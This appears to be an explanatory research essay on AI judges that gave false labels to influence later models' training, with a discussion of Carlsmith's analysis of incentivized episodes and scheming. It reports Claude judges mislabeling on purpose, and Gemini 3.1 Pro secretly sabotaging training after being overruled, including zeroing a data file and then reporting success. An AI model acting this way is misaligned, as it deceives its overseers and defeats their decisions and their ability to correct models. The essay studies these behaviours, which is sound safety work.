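A judge that objects to the use of its labels can refuse to give one. Lynch and colleagues consider this acceptable, since the user at least knows that a label is missing. When they added an explicit option to decline in one test, most Claude judges usually took it, but with the standard prompt Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 26.7%. When they reversed the consequence, the rate of wrong labels fell to 3.3% or less for every Claude judge.

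A stricter definition of compliance, which counted even ethical refusals as NON_COMPLIANT, helped more. Opus 4.8 then gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6% to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of its attempts, mostly because it refused.

The effect also appeared in a longer task, where a model ran a simulated test of another model and then wrote a report and a label. With the standard consequence, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs, Sonnet 4.6 in seven and GPT-5.4 in none. With the consequence reversed, none of the three gave the wrong label in any of 30 runs.

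Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the most accurate judges, but it interfered with a later model in another way. In a simulated research project, its team planned training that Gemini believed would stop a model from saying it withdrew its consent. The project leader had already overruled Gemini's objection. Gemini interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced a data file with zeros so that the model would still be able to say it withdrew consent, then reported success. This is weaker evidence about Gemini's motives, because the researchers had no reversed version of the scenario and because in 12 of the 20 runs Gemini mentioned that it might be in a test.

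### The episode that training rewards

A model trained on short tasks could still give weight to what happens to later models. The unit that a designer calls an episode may be shorter than what Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode, the period over which an action's consequences can affect the updates that training makes to the model. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update can depend on anything that happens after July 1. It could be far shorter, but a designer can't assume that it's as short as one conversation.

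Suppose each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training favors giving, the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Carlsmith believes simple policy-gradient training usually favors taking. An agent that starts the day with a gift of 10 ends with 11 if it takes and 10 if it gives, while an agent without a gift ends with 1 or 0. Taking earns 1 point more in both cases, and the update doesn't reinforce the earlier choice that produced the gift. Carlsmith is less sure what happens when an agent doesn't know whether it has received a gift, since an unexpectedly good day might then reinforce whatever the agent did.

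An agent can therefore come to pursue effects on later episodes in two ways. In the first, some part of the training process rewards those effects, and the agent learns to pursue them. Alignment researchers call this a failure of outer alignment, and the designer can remove the reward. In the second, the agent pursues those effects even though nothing in the process rewards them. This is a failure of inner alignment, and the designer has no such reward to remove.

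### When selection rewards sacrifice

The outer loop in the 2020 prisoner's dilemma experiments by Krueger and colleagues is an example of the first kind. It replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, which led supposedly myopic agents to cooperate. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 at each step, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Any cooperator could gain half a point by defecting now, but the outer loop compares agents by their overall performance, and the cooperators score higher.

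The outer loop had this effect even though it ranked agents on their reward at a single step, not on their total reward over time. Cooperation spread even when the loop replaced agents after every step. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step, so it is already benefiting from its earlier choice.

In another of their tests, learners predicted two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best guess for each is 0. But guessing more than 0.5 for one number makes the other exactly predictable in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's variance from the next round's error, so it lowers the expected total over the two rounds if that variance is more than 0.25. Ordinary learners almost never guessed this way, while those with an outer loop and a large population often did.

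Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that recommends articles. The outer loop made the site's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and by more. Rotating learners through copies of the environment had mostly fixed the problem in the two simpler tests, but it didn't work well on the news site.

Developers create a weak outer loop of their own when they try several training methods and keep the one that works best. Carlsmith thinks this selection pressure usually matters little compared with the direct effect of training.

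### Goals that no update rewards

The second kind needs no outer loop. Carlsmith argues that goals don't have a time limit unless training adds one. A model given five minutes for each math problem might learn the goal of solving the problem, and that goal doesn't expire after five minutes. The model may also measure its budget in tokens or clicks, which don't correspond neatly to hours or days.

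The main argument against this is that training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers reward within the episode. For example, the model would score badly if it spent its five minutes writing a letter urging mathematicians to solve the problem in the next century. Developers can also set up such choices on purpose. For instance, they can offer a model that likes gold coins a few now or more later, and train it to take the few now.

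This works best before the model understands that it is in training. A model that does understand might take the coins now so that training doesn't change its long-term goal. Carlsmith calls this scheming if the model does it to help itself or other AIs gain power later.

Training might even produce a long-term goal because it leads to this behavior. Suppose a model wants to satisfy its curiosity during each episode, which sometimes distracts it from its task. Training could raise the reward by replacing the curiosity with a better goal, or by extending it beyond the episode, so that the model does its task well now in order to explore later. But training proceeds by tiny adjustments, each of which has to help, and a model whose curiosity extends slightly further into the future may have no reason to behave differently. Carlsmith therefore has doubts about this route but doesn't rule it out.

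The Claude judges' behavior may have a simpler explanation. Developers want their models to care about some consequences that come long after a conversation ends. As Carlsmith notes, a model should refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A model that has learned this from short conversations might also object to training that makes later models less likely to refuse. Developers would then have intended its concern for the future, and its failure would be lying instead of declining.

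### What longer episodes cost

Longer episodes are one proposed remedy for end-of-episode myopia, but they also reward longer plans. In the earlier example of an agent that could take control of its own reward, doing so was worthwhile only if the episode lasted more than 25 days.

Carlsmith suspects that training on longer episodes also makes a model somewhat more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode, because the model gets more practice at predicting distant consequences and planning for them. If it then acquired a long-term goal, it would already have many of the skills to pursue it. Training on month-long episodes still doesn't reward a model for caring about the next century, and it penalizes the model for giving up reward within the month. Carlsmith describes part of his argument as a hazy intuition and doesn't cite an experiment to support it.

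Keeping episodes short doesn't always avoid the problem. A company that wants an agent to increase next year's profit can't wait a year to score each attempt, so it might reward actions that a supervisor expects to be profitable. MONA's approval works similarly. If the supervisor judges well, the agent may learn to pursue long-term profit itself, a goal that extends beyond the episode. Because the supervisor can't observe the later results, it may fail to distinguish an agent that wants to make a profit honestly from one that would accept serious harm to other people.

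### Whether useful work needs long training

People will want agents for projects that last months, so Carlsmith expects developers to train models to pursue long-term goals. But much useful work consists of shorter tasks, including AI safety work such as running brief experiments and looking for bugs.

Short-term agents can also contribute to long projects. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, and you can't devise a plan but can recognize a good next step. An AI system that cares only about your approval of each step would do best by proposing good steps, and those steps together could achieve something you couldn't have planned. The system would have no stake in the billion dollars, and so no reason to seize power to get it.

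This works only if people can tell which steps are good. In Foresight-SWE, the benchmark of delayed software defects, human developers had accepted changes whose faults appeared only later. Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard to check, and that agents trained directly on long-term results may perform better, in which case competition would favor them. It may also be easy to turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one.

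Another objection is that developers may not be able to build a system that cares only about the short term. The false labels support this to some extent, because the judge only had to give one short answer, and several Claude models still acted on what would happen afterwards. However, nobody had trained those models to be myopic, so the experiment doesn't show that such training would fail.

### Successors and customers

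Coding agents often leave defects for the next person, while Claude models acting as judges give false answers to influence later models. These findings are compatible if a model gives more weight to some events after its task than to others.

One difference is that the judge read about the consequence in a single sentence just before making its choice, while the coding agents in Foresight-SWE had to discover the later defect themselves. The agents could usually fix the defect once researchers described it. Giving a false label also took the judge no extra work, whereas looking for defects led the coding agents to solve fewer of their original tasks.

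The subject probably matters too. The judges were dealing with surveillance and distress, which Claude models often treat as moral issues, and few people would see a software bug that way. In the surveillance transcripts, protecting later models' refusals was also a way to protect citizens, who, like a customer, are outside the judge's task. So the judges' behavior doesn't show that models care more about their successors than about people.

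Researchers could test this by reversing the consequences for a customer. A judge would read a conversation in which a support agent failed to solve a problem, then label the problem solved or unsolved. In one pair of prompts, the correct label would deny the customer a refund in one prompt and secure it in the other. In a second pair, the correct label would make later models less willing to give refunds in one prompt and more willing in the other. If the judge's errors depended on the direction only in the second pair, that would suggest it gives special weight to effects on later models. If they depended on the direction in both pairs, that would suggest the judge gives weight to the customer's interests when the prompt states the consequences, and the neglect in coding tasks would more likely come from not checking for consequences. If they depended on it in neither pair, the judge might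 give weight only to more serious matters such as surveillance.
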